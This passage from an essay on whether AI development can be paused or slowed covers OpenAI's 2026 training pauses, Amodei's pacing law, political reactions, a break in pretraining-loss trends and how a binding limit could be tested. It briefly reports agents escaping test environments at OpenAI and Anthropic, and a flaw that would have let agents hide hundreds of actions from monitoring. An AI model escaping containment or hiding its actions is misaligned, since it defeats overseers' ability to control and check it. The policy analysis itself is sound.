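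OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the September pause. The model had become more persistent but needed better limits on unauthorised behaviour, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The pause didn't affect ChatGPT, and OpenAI would not restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

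The pauses would add up to a 25-day delay if each had held up everything at OpenAI for its full length. The lasting changes may matter more. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a small-scale example of differential technological development, OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, while much other work waited.

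Rivals kept working when OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models wouldn't need one if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own models had escaped from test environments, according to the Beijing report. That was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic could decide which training was non-essential. Altman told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with other companies, though Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult.

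OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading company can stop training for a few days or weeks and still release new models, but weak evidence about a limit that a company would have to obey even when it wanted to resume.

### What Amodei thinks people can slow

Dario Amodei has changed his position on slowing AI. In 2024 he thought that its basic development seemed inevitable. He was more explicit in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", where he argued that nobody could stop AI or even slow it very much. If one company held back, others would build it almost as quickly, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, in which export controls would give democracies a lead of a few years and they could use some of it to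 be careful. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Politics also seemed too slow to Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions can't keep up with AI, people can try to speed up the institutions or slow down AI, and by the autumn Amodei was asking for both.

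Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

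The waiting period would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of models and then has to wait 75 days, or about two and a half months. Each cycle now takes eight and a half months, so progress slows by about 29%. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to three and a half months, and progress slows by about 71%. Even if building took no time, a company couldn't go through more than four to six generations a year. The slowdown would be smaller if engineers kept working with the older model during the wait. The law would also have to define "much stronger", or companies could avoid the wait by taking many small steps.

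Limiting the speed of AI development wouldn't change where it leads, and Amodei doesn't want it to. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it also applies to a slowdown. If the United States and China could check that both were keeping to a slowdown, they would have most of what they needed to check a pause. Amodei could reply that a government has less reason to cheat if it expects to wait three months than if it expects to wait forever. That is a sensible forecast, but it doesn't make a pause impossible.

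Amodei is clearer about the impact claim, which he rejects. He writes that people used to imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, whereas he thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Employees, voters and the White House

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for help with slowing down before their employers did. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. MIRI's Malo Bourgon had made a similar request to Canadian MPs, for the means to halt development. The letter suggests that not everyone inside the companies thinks the pace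 is beyond human control. But signing it required little of them, and most presumably went back to work on the next model.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. This could be true even if the rules were good. Anthropic can afford risk assessments and outside evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, though a waiting period for much stronger models would mainly restrict the few companies able to build them. Like Andreessen when he complains about regulators, Sacks assumes that regulation would have an effect.

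He wasn't alone in disliking the plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that members of the Congress elected in November want stronger rules, but the president prefers light regulation and can veto a bill. If no federal limit passes in the next two years, his preferences may explain why better than anything about the technology.

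Voters seem to want more regulation than they have. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Bernie Sanders has asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But a person can favour guardrails without favouring a pause, and the 91% figure doesn't show how many would give up a useful product or accept a less valuable pension to get one.

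So far, governments have mostly encouraged companies to act rather than compelled them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei cites, recommends that the whole industry take steps like his embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing will require both joint action by the leading companies and government measures that change their incentives, but it leaves concrete proposals for later. The company has gone further on its own training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

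### The year the trend broke

Meanwhile, AI improved faster than before. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss (the loss before any reinforcement learning) of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls more in nine months (0.117) than it would in four years at the old rate (0.088).

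It is tempting to conclude that nobody is in control, since AI sped up in the very year in which companies paused and employees asked for a slowdown. But the graph couldn't have registered the pauses. Even at the new rate, an 11-day halt costs

0.156 × 11/365 ≈ 0.005

which is too small to see among 13 scattered points. The August pause wouldn't appear at all, because it stopped reinforcement learning and pretraining loss doesn't depend on that. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much the measure can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

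The cause of the acceleration matters more than its size, and one explanation is specific to OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, at about the time of the break, it released a model that its president described as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company solved an old problem, applied the ideas it had saved up, and used computing power it could have used earlier. The writer doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have considered this explanation first.

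Other measures also suggest that the timing depended on the company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, compares the leading companies on an index of capability. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress on three of four measures, and the best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The decision to develop reasoning models seems to have sped up progress, and the two companies benefited more than a year apart.

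If AI improved on a schedule that no company could influence, we wouldn't expect breaks like these at different companies at different times. That counts against a strict autonomy claim about pace. Barnett and colleagues could still accept every detail, because Anthropic eventually got there and OpenAI may have recovered quickly after its two lost years, but nobody was trying to prevent these advances.

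Another explanation for the break is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the relevant abilities were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If this is the main cause, a company's decisions could matter less each month, because each improvement would help produce another. But the company would still be deciding to use its newest model for research, and Amodei's waiting period targets that decision.

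Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures to help with setting limits, even though they would show competitors where the company stood. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

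OpenAI's apparent recovery suggests how much continued research could matter during a halt to large training runs. Suppose that two-thirds of a year's progress comes from ideas that researchers can keep finding during the halt. They can use those ideas almost as soon as training resumes, so a one-year halt delays progress by only about four months. A limit that also covered experiments would cost more and delay AI for longer.

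### How to test a binding limit

A proper test would need a limit that companies had a strong reason to break. Governments would set the limit in advance, using a measure that covered reinforcement learning, because o3 would have counted as no stronger than GPT-4o under a limit on pretraining loss alone. The limit would apply to every developer able to cross it, including those in China, and someone other than the developers would decide when it ended.

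Outsiders would also need to see what was going on. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In an earlier trial, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Inspectors enforcing a limit would need the power to verify such fixes and to keep training stopped if they weren't satisfied.

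The limit should also outlast the leaders' advantage over their followers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. A company that pauses for 11 days can therefore resume well ahead of them, but if it paused alone for a year, the followers could overtake it. The followers might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' work, but no leading company has paused long enough to test this.

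A six-month halt in pretraining would be long enough to show up in METR's data. At the recent rate of progress, the loss would end up 0.078 higher than without the halt, a difference equal to about three and a half years of progress at the old rate. If the loss then soon dropped back to the trend line from before the halt, the halt would have only postponed the work, but if progress resumed from where it had stopped, the halt would have set the companies back the full six months.

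Even a successful limit of this kind would affect only the pace of AI development. Testing whether people can refuse superintelligence itself would require a limit with no expiry date, which governments kept enforcing after companies were able to exceed it and expected to profit from doing so. If someone exceeded it despite inspections and heavy penalties in all the leading countries, that would be real evidence for the autonomy claim. If everyone complied for ten years, Barnett and colleagues could still call it a delay, as they do with human cloning, but it would be far longer than any delay AI companies or governments have tried.
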